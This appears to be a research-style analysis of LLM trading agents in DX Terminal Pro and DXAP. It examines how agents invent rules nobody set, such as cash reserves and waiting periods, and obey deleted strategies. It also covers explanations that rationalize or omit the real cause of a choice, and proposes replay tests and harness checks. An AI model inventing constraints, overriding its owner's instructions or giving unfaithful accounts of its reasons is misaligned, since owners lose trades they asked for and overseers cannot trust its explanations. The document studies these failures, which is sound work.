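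The Hygentra result can't show that concrete mandates prevent invented rules either. Software carried out the agents' exits, so it accounts for some of the adherence, and a record of closed positions leaves out decisions to wait. The DX Terminal Pro logs include those decisions and the strategy text in force on each turn. DXRG could use the logs to compare fabrication rates under vague and concrete mandates, but it hasn't published that comparison.

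## How an agent's memory produces and preserves rules

A rule that an agent invents on one turn does little damage if it is gone by the next. In Alpha Arena, models had no record of their past actions, so most invented rules would have disappeared after one turn. DX Terminal Pro put each agent's recent decisions back into its prompt, so an invented rule could reappear five minutes later, next to the owner's real instructions.

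### How a reason becomes a precedent

The memory log in DX Terminal Pro appeared under the heading "Previous decisions". Each line had a timestamp, the action (buy, sell or observe) and the details the agent had submitted with it. These details presumably included the agent's one- or two-line explanation, because every action required one. A line about an observation would have contained little else.

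An invented cash reserve could become a rule in five steps:

1. An agent sees nothing worth buying. It observes, and its note says that it is keeping 20% of the vault in cash.
2. The harness adds the observation and the note to the log.
3. On the next turn, the harness prints the log in a new prompt, along with the owner's settings and strategies.
4. The model needs a reason for its next action, finds the 20% in the prompt, and treats it as a policy it must follow.
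5. The agent observes again and cites the reserve, so the log now mentions it twice.

The first note was true, since the vault did hold 20% in cash. The fabrication happens at the fourth step, when the model treats an earlier decision as binding on later ones. After an hour, the log could contain a dozen mentions of the reserve, with nothing to show that it began as a passing remark.

Barton and colleagues found in pre-launch tests that agents treated past decisions as precedent. Telling agents not to do this was one of three edits that together cut fabricated sell rules from 57% to 3%. The loop explains how a rule can persist, but the researchers don't report how many invented rules were already in an agent's log when the agent cited them, so we can't tell how often this happened.

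The live results suggest that agents did not keep copying invented rules from their logs and adding new ones. If they had, the fabrication rate should have risen over the three weeks, and it did not. Barton and colleagues still class the live fabrications as memory contamination, but they do not report a test of that explanation.

Better evidence that agents copy their own records comes from outside trading. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the software retrieved the most similar earlier tasks and showed the agent how it had handled them. The more similar the old and new tasks were, the more the agent's new output resembled its old one. This improved results when the old output was right and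 worsened them when it was wrong.

Xiong and colleagues then varied what the software stored. All versions began with the same 100 to 180 examples. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the software added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
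| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, and clearly worse for two of the agents. A trading agent may be especially prone to this kind of copying, because two turns five minutes apart have nearly identical inputs. The comparison is imperfect because Xiong and colleagues presented old attempts as worked examples to learn from, while DXRG's final prompt presented them as history. The most successful filter is also unavailable in trading, because nobody can check a decision to wait against a known answer.

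Some agents write rules for themselves because they are asked to. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a simulated market in which 20 or 24 agents traded a single stock for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Each agent kept one text file of plans and another of insights, and the harness included both in the agent's next prompt. After the practice rounds, the prompt instructed each agent to write "a comprehensive set of rules for yourself".

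If an agent in this market refuses to pay more than 14 for the stock because of a limit in its file, it is not following a fabricated rule, because it had a valid instruction to make rules. It would be fabricating only if it claimed that the market's organizers had set the limit. Agents there also rewrote their files every round and could drop rules that no longer made sense. In DX Terminal Pro, by contrast, nobody had asked for rules, and agents had no tool for correcting the log.

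### Elapsed turns as a trading signal

Agents could also see in the log how much time had passed between their trades. In the tests before launch, some agents treated this as a trading signal, with remarks such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago" (a tick is one turn). Barton and colleagues call this cadence trading. An agent might happen to trade twice, six turns apart, then see the gap in its log and treat six turns as its schedule. Each trade made on schedule adds another six-turn gap to the log.

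The number six has no meaning in the market because the length of a turn depends on how often the harness calls the model. If DXRG had called its agents every ten minutes instead of every five, six turns would have taken an hour.

However, agents sometimes have good reason to count turns, because the final prompt imposes waiting periods of eight ticks between a sale and a repurchase of the same token and four ticks between two purchases. An agent is therefore right to wait if it wants to buy back a token it sold six ticks ago, and right to conclude that it may buy more six ticks after a purchase. It fabricates a rule only if it decides that a trade is due or forbidden because six ticks have passed, when no waiting period supports that conclusion. DXRG has not published the version of the prompt it was testing, so some remarks it classed as cadence trading may have been legitimate checks.

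Barton and colleagues say that after they changed the prompt and the log, cadence trading became less common in the traces they sampled. They give no rate for before or after the changes.

### Shorter logs with labelled sources

As remedies, DXRG kept the log short and recent and filtered out repeated observations so that they would not form a rhythm. It also stated in the prompt that the five-minute interval is "infrastructure timing, not a trading signal", and told agents to evaluate each turn independently.

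A simple model shows why the length of the log matters. Suppose the log holds the last *m* decisions, and an agent repeats an invented rule with probability *q* on any turn when the rule is in the log. The rule drops out only after *m* turns in a row without a repeat, which has probability (1 − *q*)ᵐ. After the first mention, the expected number of repeats is therefore

1 / (1 − *q*)ᵐ − 1.

If *q* is 0.2, this gives about 2 repeats for a log of 5 decisions, 8 for a log of 10, and 86 for a log of 20. DXRG has not published *q* or the log length. In practice, *q* probably rises as mentions accumulate, which would increase the number of repeats for a long log even further.

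A log that is too short can also cause an agent to repeat a trade. Suppose an owner writes a high-priority instruction to sell half of a holding. The prompt tells the agent to work out whether such an instruction is pending or completed, and the main evidence is the sale in its log. If that entry has dropped out, the agent may sell half of what remains. Agents also needed the log to avoid reversing a recent trade, so DXRG could not simply remove it.

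Labelling sources addresses a different problem, which is that a strategy quoted in an old note reads much like a current one. The final prompt put the owner's strategies in their own section, with instructions to treat only those as binding and to ignore strategy text anywhere else. An agent that followed these instructions could read about a deleted strategy in its log without obeying it.

DXRG also considered letting agents search an archive of their older text. Barton and colleagues found that passages retrieved by similarity of meaning often increased the risk of hallucination, because the market, the settings and the strategies had changed since the agent wrote those passages. They concluded that the agent already had most of the information it needed from account balances, past transactions and the status of current strategies. They describe this as an observation outside their main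 evaluation and give no figures.

### A strategy that outlived its deletion

DXRG's second fleet of agents, which ran on its successor system DXAP, had memory files that could accumulate text for weeks. The published record runs from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Users created 500 to 599 agents, depending on how they are counted, and 91 to 117 were active at a time. The agents traded about 100 perpetuals at live prices from the exchange Hyperliquid. Most had simulated accounts that started with $10,000, but six users' agents traded real money in positions of $14 to $2,000.

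The harness called each agent on a schedule, from every 15 minutes to every four hours, and agents could set triggers that called them at other times. An agent could use several of its ten tools in a turn, whereas agents in DX Terminal Pro could take only one action. Nearly all active agents used the model qwen3.7-plus. They completed 231,638 turns and 14,596 trades. By July 26, the fleet had lost about $217,000, most of it presumably simulated.

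Barton and colleagues describe one agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. This is the clearest published case of an agent trading repeatedly on a rule that was no longer valid, but the paper doesn't report how many other agents did the same.

Memory is the likely cause, because deleting a strategy from the settings does not delete what an agent has written about it. But Barton and colleagues don't show a memory entry that preserved the text. If the harness had kept sending an outdated copy of the settings, the agent would have behaved the same way, and the problem would have needed a different fix.

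A ghost strategy is particularly hard for an owner to stop. The owner has already deleted the strategy, which should have ended it, and the settings page shows nothing left to delete. An owner who notices an agent keeping an invented reserve can at least write an instruction against it.

Clearing the strategy from the agent's memory might not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, separate the record of what an agent did from the lessons it drew. They describe how a faulty lesson can return after its deletion:

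*s*ₒₗₔ → *e* → *H* → *s*ₙₑᵥᵥ

Here, *s*<sub>old</sub> is the old lesson, *e* is the record of a task the agent carried out under its influence, *H* is the set of records the agent later consults, and *s*<sub>new</sub> is the lesson it draws from them. Suppose an owner deletes a strategy to buy only bitcoin. The agent's record still shows 30 bitcoin purchases and nothing else, so the agent may conclude that it trades only bitcoin. It would then have derived the rule again from its own trades, even though the deleted text was no longer in its memory.

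Wang and colleagues found associations between agents' earlier and later lessons, but say only that these are consistent with this process. They propose keeping the records, having the agent write new guidance for each task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. The agent then has no stored rule to reuse, though the researchers acknowledge that the records can still pass on an error.

False beliefs in memory can lead to fabricated rules too. Once a DXAP agent has recorded funding income that its simulated account never paid, it can use the claim to justify keeping a losing position open, and may then invent a minimum holding time.

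### What gets lost when an agent rewrites its notes

A memory file that keeps growing eventually takes up too much of the prompt. Compaction means rewriting the file to shorten it. In DXAP, about 51,000 of the 77,269 memory operations (66%) were compactions, or one for every four or five turns if the counts of operations and turns cover the same period. According to Barton and colleagues, 40% of the compactions made the file longer.

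The model regenerates the whole file at each compaction, so it can drop a condition or add a requirement every time. A longer file doesn't prove that the agent invented something, since it may have added new information while rewriting the old. Barton and colleagues report no comparison of the files' contents before and after compaction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how much a summary can change an investment judgement. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each document in a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the document or the summary and gave probabilities that the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish.

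When the model read summaries instead of the originals, the most likely label changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these changes were random, because a model can give a different answer when it reads the same document twice. Rereading the originals changed the label for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

Lost qualifications were probably one reason the labels changed. Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts and classified them. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a label, the original label returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts.

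An agent's notes could lose their qualifications in the same way. An owner might write "keep some cash while the market is falling", and the agent might shorten this to "keep cash". Without the condition, the note becomes a permanent reserve requirement that nobody set. Shortening "up to 33%" to "33%" in a note would produce the number hardening DXRG saw in its tests, even if the original prompt was clear.

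The results don't measure the rate for trading agents. Company filings are much longer than an agent's notes, and few compactions would cut a file by 96%. But Lee and colleagues tested a single summary of each document, while a DXAP agent could rewrite its file many times, always working from the previous version.

Asking for better summaries partly helped. When the prompt told GPT-5.4-mini to keep the details needed to interpret each point, changed labels fell to 21.2% for filings. For calls, they fell only to 22.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. A harness can avoid the problem for the owner's instructions by never summarizing them. It can instead print the current text on every turn, as DX Terminal Pro did.

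### Did writing to memory cause losses?

Agents in DXAP that wrote to memory more often tended to make less money. Barton and colleagues report a correlation of −0.200 (*p* = 0.002) under the heading "Memory is a contamination channel". The relationship is weak, since the frequency of memory writes accounts for only about 4% of the variation in earnings. With a standard test, the correlation and *p*-value imply about 230 data points, so each was probably an agent rather than a turn.

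The correlation doesn't show that memory caused the losses. Losses may have led agents to write more, because a stopped-out trade or a liquidation gives them something to record. Frequent trading may also have caused both the losses and the writing. Agents with a momentum strategy and the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the fleet's positions but had 62% of its liquidations. They probably had more turns and more to write about, and probably would have lost money even without a memory file.

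Timing is another possible explanation, since an agent active mainly in a bad week would have different profits from one active in a good week, and perhaps different reasons to take notes. Barton and colleagues withdrew two claims about profitable groups after checking when each group had traded. They class the memory result as "firm", but their criteria for that grade mostly guard against chance findings and don't establish a cause.

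Saving an owner's exit price and saving an imaginary funding payment also count equally in the correlation, as one memory write each. To find out whether memory caused losses, DXRG would have to give the same strategy to two groups of agents and let only one group keep notes.

### The case for keeping a memory

An agent without memory has to work out its plan again every turn, and it may give up a sensible position because the model words its reasoning differently. Ouyang and Sui provide the most direct evidence that agents act on plans they wrote earlier. They classified each plan as buying, selling or neither by counting its words related to buying and selling. Across almost 69,000 decisions, an agent was about 40 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the round after it wrote a plan to buy than in the round after it wrote a plan to sell.

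Ouyang and Sui call the written text a causal driver of trading, but their comparison doesn't establish this. Every agent had the files, so nobody knows how consistent the agents would have been without them. A model that sees similar prices two rounds in a row might plan to buy and then buy, whether or not it reads its plan.

An agent can also follow a bad plan. The prompt gave the stock's value as exactly 14 units at all times, but in markets of GPT-4o Mini agents the price was off by about 10 units on average (root mean square). DeepSeek V3 agents had the same kind of files and kept the price almost exactly at 14.

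Memory does improve performance in controlled comparisons outside trading. Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents with a memory of past attempts did better than agents without one in all nine combinations of model and task. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 84.4% of the household tasks with this memory and 70.4% without it. Agents that stored only their lessons also did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations.

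Agents that stored both records and lessons did worse than agents that stored only records in seven of the nine combinations. Writing new guidance for each task and then discarding it gave the best result of all the methods in seven of the nine, including 96.0% on the household tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next. These results favour keeping a record of what happened and being much more selective about keeping conclusions. However, the tasks had clear outcomes that showed whether an attempt had worked. A trading agent can make money on a bad decision, so its record is less reliable to learn from.

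DX Terminal Pro's log was partly in line with this advice because it listed actions rather than lessons. But if each action came with the agent's explanation, the log also preserved the agent's conclusions. An agent could still check a waiting period with a log of only the time, token, amount and price, and that log would not contain the sentence about a 20% reserve.

An agent can keep to a plan without storing it as prose. Barton and colleagues found that the journals of ten DXAP agents were all empty. Yet in 131 exits from positions with a preset stop and target, they found no case of an agent abandoning its plan. The agents had entered the exit prices through a trading tool, which stored them as orders, so the model didn't have to remember or correctly interpret a note in later turns.

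## Whether the stated rule drives the trade

When an agent writes that it must sell to meet an invented reserve requirement, and then sells, the trace doesn't show whether the requirement caused the sale. The model may have been likely to sell anyway, perhaps because the price was falling, and produced the requirement as a rationalization, a reason that accompanies a decision without causing it.

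The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If the requirement caused the sale, a developer can prevent the sale by removing whatever suggested the requirement, such as law-like wording in the prompt. If the requirement was a rationalization, removing its source changes only the reason the agent gives for selling, so the developer has to find the real cause or have the harness block the sale. The number of invented rules can fall in either case.

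The rule appears in the trace before the action, but it may not have caused the action. A language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so a stated rule can influence the action that follows. The prompt also influences the action directly, and it may have made a sale very likely before the model wrote the rule. A rule that starts as a rationalization can also cause later trades through the agent's memory.

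### Poker agents that overrode their own rule

In poker, a researcher can calculate what a stated rule requires and compare it with what the agent does. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator. In the main test, each agent wrote down two numbers before acting. One was its equity *E*, which is its estimated chance of winning. The other was the pot odds *O*, which is the cost of staying in the hand divided by the size of the pot after paying that cost. It then restated a rule from its prompt and announced a decision:

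- fold if *E* < *O*
- raise if *E* > *O* + 0.05
- otherwise call

Agents almost always carried out the decision they announced. The action contradicted the announcement in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained a labeled decision.

These rates depend on how the agents' decisions are labeled. When Wang used a simple program to infer the decision from the agents' free text, the apparent inconsistency was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program took the last phrase that looked like a decision, but agents often mention several options before choosing one. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. A count of invented trading rules could be wrong in a similar way if it includes reserve rules that an agent considers but rejects.

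The agents were less reliable at drawing the right decision from their own reasoning. Of 1,928 fully labeled decisions by Haiku, 218 (11.3%) didn't follow from the numbers and rule it had just written. In one example, it gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule required a raise because the equity was well above the threshold of 0.217, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents", an exception that wasn't in the prompt.

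So a real rule may not determine what an agent does, even when the agent restates it correctly and with plausible numbers. Haiku did mention its exception, so a reader of the whole trace would have had a clue to the decision, but it is unclear whether the exception caused that decision or merely justified it.

In 99.5% of the 218 cases, Haiku chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Its stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so most of these decisions were not close. Wang attributes the caution partly to hedging, because a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions.

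This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 99.5% may reflect how often the rule required a raise as well as any caution in the model. When an agent can stay in the hand for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 5%. Many good players wouldn't raise with a hand barely above that threshold. When the rule requires a raise, every possible departure from it is more cautious. Wang doesn't report how often the rule required a fold, where a reckless departure would be easiest to see.

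Wang then told some of the Haiku agents to apply the rule mechanically, without qualifications, and to raise even with a weak-looking hand. These agents broke the stated rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for agents at the same tables without the instruction. Of the remaining violations, 96.4% were still cautious. The instruction changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. But because it both banned qualifications and required raises, the result doesn't show that the written qualifications had caused the earlier calls.

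DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule in only 3.1% of fully labeled decisions. Its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates of its equity and from close decisions. A developer who finds that one model overrides its rules can't assume that others do.

### Explanations in complex situations

Explanations may become less reliable as situations get more complex, and a trading agent has to weigh more information than a poker player with two cards. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six models at poker tables that also included simple rule-based players. Before each action, the model wrote a short explanation and a structured record of its decision. Other language models then judged whether the explanation was faithful.

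The judges classified an explanation as rationalized if it contradicted the action or the state of the game, gave an implausible justification, or left out beliefs relevant to the decision. Across 2,427 decisions, the share of explanations classified as rationalized was 31% before any shared cards were dealt and between 61% and 65% in the three later stages. The share was 77% for risky actions and 38% for other actions.

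An explanation labeled "rationalized" here may still give the real reason for an action. The judges checked whether explanations were complete and consistent with the game, but they couldn't observe what had caused an action. They could therefore fault a vague explanation that named the true cause or accept a polished one that was false. Wang and colleagues also found that the judges were less reliable after the shared cards appeared, so judging errors may account for some of the increase. A separate set of fixed checks found a similar pattern at lower rates, which rose from 15% to between 27% and 39%.

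The comparison by risk is less convincing because the fixed checks flagged every high-risk action as rationalized, which suggests that the criteria for risk and for rationalization overlapped.

A DX Terminal Pro agent has to consider twelve tokens, five sliders, several strategies and a log, so its task is probably closer to the later stages of a poker hand than to the first. Wang and colleagues also claim that models in Alpha Arena often gave explanations that did not match their trades, but provide no count.

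### Token names that moved choices

A researcher can show that an agent's explanation is incomplete by changing one input and finding that the agent's choices change but its explanation doesn't mention that input. Wang credits a controlled 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues with establishing this. They found that misleading features of a prompt influenced models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention those features.

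DXRG ran a similar experiment on trading, called MEMEbench, which Barton and colleagues describe briefly in their April paper. DXRG reconstructed live trading situations with their market statistics and rotated the token names, using 383 names and 18,560 model calls. Models chose tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. DXRG found similar biases in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models.

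The names rotated across the same market data, so the data can't explain why animal names did better. This is the clearest trading evidence that an agent's explanation can leave out something that affected its choice. It doesn't show that the explanations were entirely false, since the market data may also have influenced each choice. Barton and colleagues don't report the size of the effect, so it may have changed only a few decisions.

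The explanations in MEMEbench cited real data rather than fabricated rules, but a fabricated rule could also differ from the real reason for a trading decision. Suppose an agent passes over a token because of its dull name but writes that the token has not met a minimum trading volume, which the agent invented. If a developer forbids invented volume thresholds, the agent may still pass over the token because of its name.

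Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a comparable gap between GPT's estimates and its investment advice. He showed GPT a randomly chosen, irrelevant image before each choice between a stock and a bond. In one example with a negative image, GPT estimated a 0.8 probability that the stock was good, which implied buying it, but didn't recommend buying it.

### Stating the liquidation distance

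A DXAP prompt required agents to state their liquidation distance before opening a position, but agents that stated it chose the same position sizes as those that didn't.

The arithmetic suggests why the calculation had so little effect. Suppose an agent bets on a rising price, entering at price *P* with leverage *L*, and the exchange closes the position when the agent's remaining stake falls to a fraction *m* of the position's value. Ignoring fees, this happens at the price

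*P*\* = *P*(1 − 1/*L*) / (1 − *m*).

In DXAP's simulated accounts, *m* was 0.4%, so the agent's choice of leverage determined how far the price could fall before a position closed. That fall was about 19.7% with fivefold leverage and about 9.6% with tenfold leverage.

Leverage depended mainly on the agent's configuration. Barton and colleagues found that each step up on the risk slider was associated with an increase of 0.425 in leverage, and that stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, even though typical hourly price moves were almost six times as large in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Agents could calculate the liquidation distance correctly without changing the leverage that determined it.

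The liquidation rates are harder to interpret. A larger share of positions ended in liquidation when agents stated the distance, and Barton and colleagues take the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. This is plausible because agents were not randomly assigned to state the distance, and writing down a number should not make a price fall.

However, the same reasoning weakens the finding about position sizes. If the agents that stated the distance were already more aggressive, they might have taken larger positions without the calculation. Equal sizes could then mean that the calculation restrained them. DXRG could test this by randomly assigning agents to prompts with and without the requirement, then comparing all the agents in each group, whether or not they complied.

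### Caution learned in training

If an invented rule is only a rationalization, something else must have caused the action. For refusals to trade, one candidate is a general caution learned in training. Books and articles about investing often advise readers to diversify, keep some cash and avoid chasing prices. A model trained on this advice may tend to wait before it has any specific reason, and then invent a reserve requirement or a waiting period to justify waiting. If so, a developer who banned the reserve requirement would see the agent keep waiting and give a different reason.

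Jake Nesler's agent, which kept returning to large, stable companies, fits this explanation. He eventually got it to take more risk. The Los Angeles Times reports that it then gained about 7% in 30 days, against about 4.5% for the S&P 500, with falls of as much as 22% along the way. Its caution was a default he could change, much like Haiku's caution in poker. But one example isn't enough to show that training caused the preference.

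DXRG's second fleet is evidence that models are not strongly cautious in general. Relative to the size of their accounts, DXAP agents typically took positions more than four times as large as those of ordinary traders on the same exchange. About 78% of their new positions were bets on rising prices, compared with about 60% for those traders. They also tended to take larger positions in more volatile tokens. Their owners' settings explain some of this, but a strongly cautious model would presumably have reduced its leverage when prices became more volatile.

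Learned caution also can't explain every invented motive in DX Terminal Pro. It could explain "buffer rebuild", but "idle ETH urgency" is a reason to spend cash quickly. A model could have learned that motive in training too, since some investment writing warns against leaving cash idle. Since training could explain almost any invented rule, this explanation needs a test that could prove it wrong.

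### A replay test

Most of the evidence so far concerns real rules, real data or poker. To find out whether an invented rule drives a trade, a researcher could replay a turn in which an agent cited one. Suppose an agent sold a token to restore a 20% cash reserve that nobody had required, and its memory log contained an old note about keeping 20% in cash. The researcher would run the saved situation many times in each of three versions:

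| Version | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | None |
| Source removed | Neutral text of similar length replaces the note about cash |
| Rule denied | The note stays, and a new sentence states that the vault has no reserve requirement |

For every run, the researcher would record whether the agent sold the token and whether it cited the reserve.

The unchanged version is needed because a model often chooses differently in the same situation. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 cases three times each and didn't allow the models to stay out of the market. One model, claude-fable-5, changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of the cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90–95%. The agents had many tokens to choose from, so a choice between selling and not selling would probably be more stable. In another comparison, DXRG gave groups of agents identical prompts, and their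 results still differed by about $3,500.

Picking a situation because the agent cited the reserve in the original run also creates a selection problem. Suppose the agent would cite the reserve in only 20% of runs of that situation. It will then cite the reserve in about 20% of replays even if the prompt is unchanged, and comparing the edited versions with the original run would make this drop look like a successful repair.

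The combination of sales and citations would then help to separate the explanations:

| Result, compared with the unchanged version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sales and citations both fall when the note is removed | The note suggested the rule, and the rule contributed to the sale |
| Citations fall in both edited versions, but sales don't | The rule was a rationalization |
| Removing the note has no effect, but denying the rule reduces both | The rule contributed to the sale but came from elsewhere, such as another passage or the model's training |
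| Sales fall, but citations don't | The edit affected the sale in some other way |
| Neither falls in either version | The note was not the source, and the agent ignored the denial, so the test is inconclusive |

Even the result in the first row would leave some doubt. The note might affect the sale directly, for example by reminding the agent that it usually holds more cash, and the agent might cite the rule only as a by-product. To check this, the researcher could edit the trace instead of the prompt, deleting the sentence about the reserve after the model writes it and letting the model continue from there. If the model still sold just as often, the sentence probably wasn't necessary for the sale. Wang describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that used related methods, including cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes.

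Besides removing the rule, telling an agent that it has no reserve requirement might encourage it to spend its cash, just as telling Haiku to raise made it raise more often. A fourth version could use a sentence of similar length to deny an irrelevant rule, such as one about the time of day. If sales fell just as much, the researcher would know that the content of the denial wasn't responsible.

Earlier experiments suggest that such tests can detect real effects. Wang and colleagues edited one number in an agent's profile of an opponent, such as how aggressive the opponent was, and changed nothing else. The edit would move a score of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08. Actions changed in about 26% of cases, and nearly 90% of the shifts were in the expected direction. They ran each condition 50 times per model, and a comparison with unedited reruns showed that random variation couldn't explain the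 pattern.

In the board-game experiment described earlier, telling the models in one sentence that the rules were complete stopped them from adding an unnecessary safeguard. Adding the safeguard was an action, so the sentence changed what the models did as well as how they explained it. This is the best available evidence that denying an imaginary rule can prevent the action that goes with it, though the models were designing software with no money at stake.

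A test that hides asset names would also be easy to add. Jeon's *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* replaces tickers and company names with anonymous labels to check whether trading signals depend on what a model remembers about them. In the reserve example, a researcher could hide the token's name in every version to keep the model's associations with that name from affecting the sale.

The test would need more samples than DXRG used for each slider level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sales from 60% to 40%, a researcher needs about 100 runs of each version. With 60 runs of each, the difference would have to be about 25 percentage points to give the same chance of detection. Testing one situation would also provide little evidence about invented rules in general. Running three versions 100 times each in 100 situations would take only 30,000 calls, or 0.4% of the calls DX Terminal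 Pro made in its 21 days.

Invented reasons to wait would take more runs to test, because agents traded on only about 4% of turns. Detecting an increase from 4% to 8% would take about 550 runs of each version. The researcher could reduce that number by choosing turns on which the agent had a good reason to trade, such as a price that had just reached the level in an owner's strategy. If the agent cited an invented waiting period on such a turn, but bought the token when told in the prompt that no waiting period applied, the invented rule had probably prevented a trade the owner had asked for.

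## Checks before a trade, and the effect of better models

The harness can block a sale that no real rule supports, even if a developer can't tell whether an invented rule caused it. To do this, the harness would need to check that the rule an agent cites exists, is still active, and matches the agent's description of it. DX Terminal Pro's order checks covered only balances, permitted tokens, size and slippage (the gap between the expected and the actual price).

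Order checks limit the damage from some invented rules. Barton and colleagues report that the account that traded for each vault could submit swaps but couldn't withdraw funds, change the owner's settings or call other contracts. An agent that invented a duty to send the vault's ETH elsewhere therefore couldn't do it. Owners could also cap each trade at as little as 5% of the available ETH, which limited how much an agent could spend for any one invented reason.

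A sale to rebuild a reserve that the agent invented can pass every order check, and if the agent invents a reason to wait, there is no order to check. Tighter limits would not solve this, because a limit that blocked the sale would also block an identical sale that the owner had requested.

### What the 99.9% settlement rate counts

DXRG reports that 99.9% of valid transactions in DX Terminal Pro settled. Barton and colleagues count a transaction as valid if the harness could parse the model's reply, the order passed the checks, and the harness submitted it. They say they count malformed replies and rejected orders separately, but the paper gives no total for them.

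Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 950 are observations and 50 are orders. The harness rejects ten of the orders and submits the other 40, which all settle. The settlement rate is 100%, although a fifth of the orders were faulty. It would still be 100% if five of the 40 trades rested on invented rules. That would be 12.5% of trades, close to the 13.3% measured at launch.

The settlement rate is useful for judging whether the software can deliver an order to the blockchain. In September, Barton and colleagues listed it among their limitations because it comes from a single internal source. They also describe a related problem in DXAP. In one comparison, 14.9% of tool calls failed but were reported as successful by the system that carried the messages, because the error message arrived inside a successful reply.

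### A reason check, step by step

For a reason check to work, the agent has to submit its reason in a form that software can test. With each order it would give the identifier of the rule it relies on, the exact words, and any numbers it used. The harness would keep a list of the rules in force on that turn, each with its text, priority, expiry and, where possible, a condition written in code. DX Terminal Pro had some of this already, since owners' strategies carried labels such as "strategy1", priorities and expiry dates. Its prompt told agents to cite exact text, but the following check would run outside the model:

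1. Look up the identifier in the list of rules in force.
2. Search for the quoted words in that rule's current text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals.
3. Confirm that the rule has not expired, that the agent has not already completed it, and that no higher-priority rule forbids the trade.
4. Compare every number in the order and the explanation with the rule's text or the account data.
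5. Test the rule's condition against the harness's own market data.
6. If every step succeeds, pass the order to the order checks. Otherwise, refuse it and record which steps failed.

Suppose a vault holds 100,000 units of a token that it bought at an average price of 0.000010 ETH. The owner's strategy2, which has high priority and expires in five days, reads "Sell half if the price falls 15% below my average entry". In the first case, the price falls to 0.0000084 ETH and the agent sells 50,000 units under strategy2. In the second, the price falls to 0.0000095 ETH and the agent sells 20,000 units, citing strategy2 with the words "maintain a 20% cash reserve".

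| Check | Sale under the owner's strategy | Sale for an invented reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks | Pass | Pass |
| Identifier | Pass | Pass: strategy2 exists |
| Exact words | Pass | Fail: the words are not in strategy2 |
| Expiry and priority | Pass | Pass |
| Numbers | Pass: 15% and half both match | Fail: strategy2 contains no 20% |
| Condition | Pass: the price is down 16% | Fail: the price is down 5% |
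| Result | Submit | Refuse |

An agent that cited "Rule A" would fail the identifier check. So would one that followed a ghost strategy, provided the harness read the list of rules from the owner's current settings and not from the agent's memory. An agent that justified the second sale by quoting strategy2 correctly would pass the exact-wording check but fail the condition check.

### Real text, wrongly applied

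The check is weakest when an agent quotes a real but vague rule. "Thesis broken" was a valid reason to sell in DX Terminal Pro's final prompt. An agent selling to rebuild an imaginary reserve could quote those words exactly. The harness would have no number or condition to test, so it would have to accept every such sale or refuse them all.

A developer could narrow this gap by making agents state a testable condition when they buy, as Nof1 did with the invalidation conditions in Alpha Arena. "Thesis broken" would then mean that the price or volume had crossed a recorded level. Owners' strategies also need testable conditions, because software can test "sell half if the price falls 15%" but not "sell if the mood turns". If another model translates the owner's sentence into code, it may add a threshold the owner didn't specify, so the owner should confirm the translation before trading starts.

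The other main drawback is false refusals. If a check blocks 90% of trades with invented reasons and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, about 27% of the blocked trades would have valid reasons at the launch fabrication rate of 13.3%, and about 46% would at the later rate of 6.1%. The check therefore looks worse as the agents improve, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Blocking a needless sale saves the owner a 2.3% fee, but blocking a genuine stop-loss leaves the owner holding a token that might fall by 30% that day. The harness could let the agent correct a misquotation and try again. However, an agent that learns why its order failed could also search for a real rule that will pass the check, while its motive for the trade stays the same.

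### Checking decisions to wait

The same software could check the reasons agents give for observing. Matching text takes little compute, so checking about 7.2 million observations would be practical. Deciding what to do when a check fails is harder, since refusing an observation doesn't produce a trade, and forcing a trade would be reckless.

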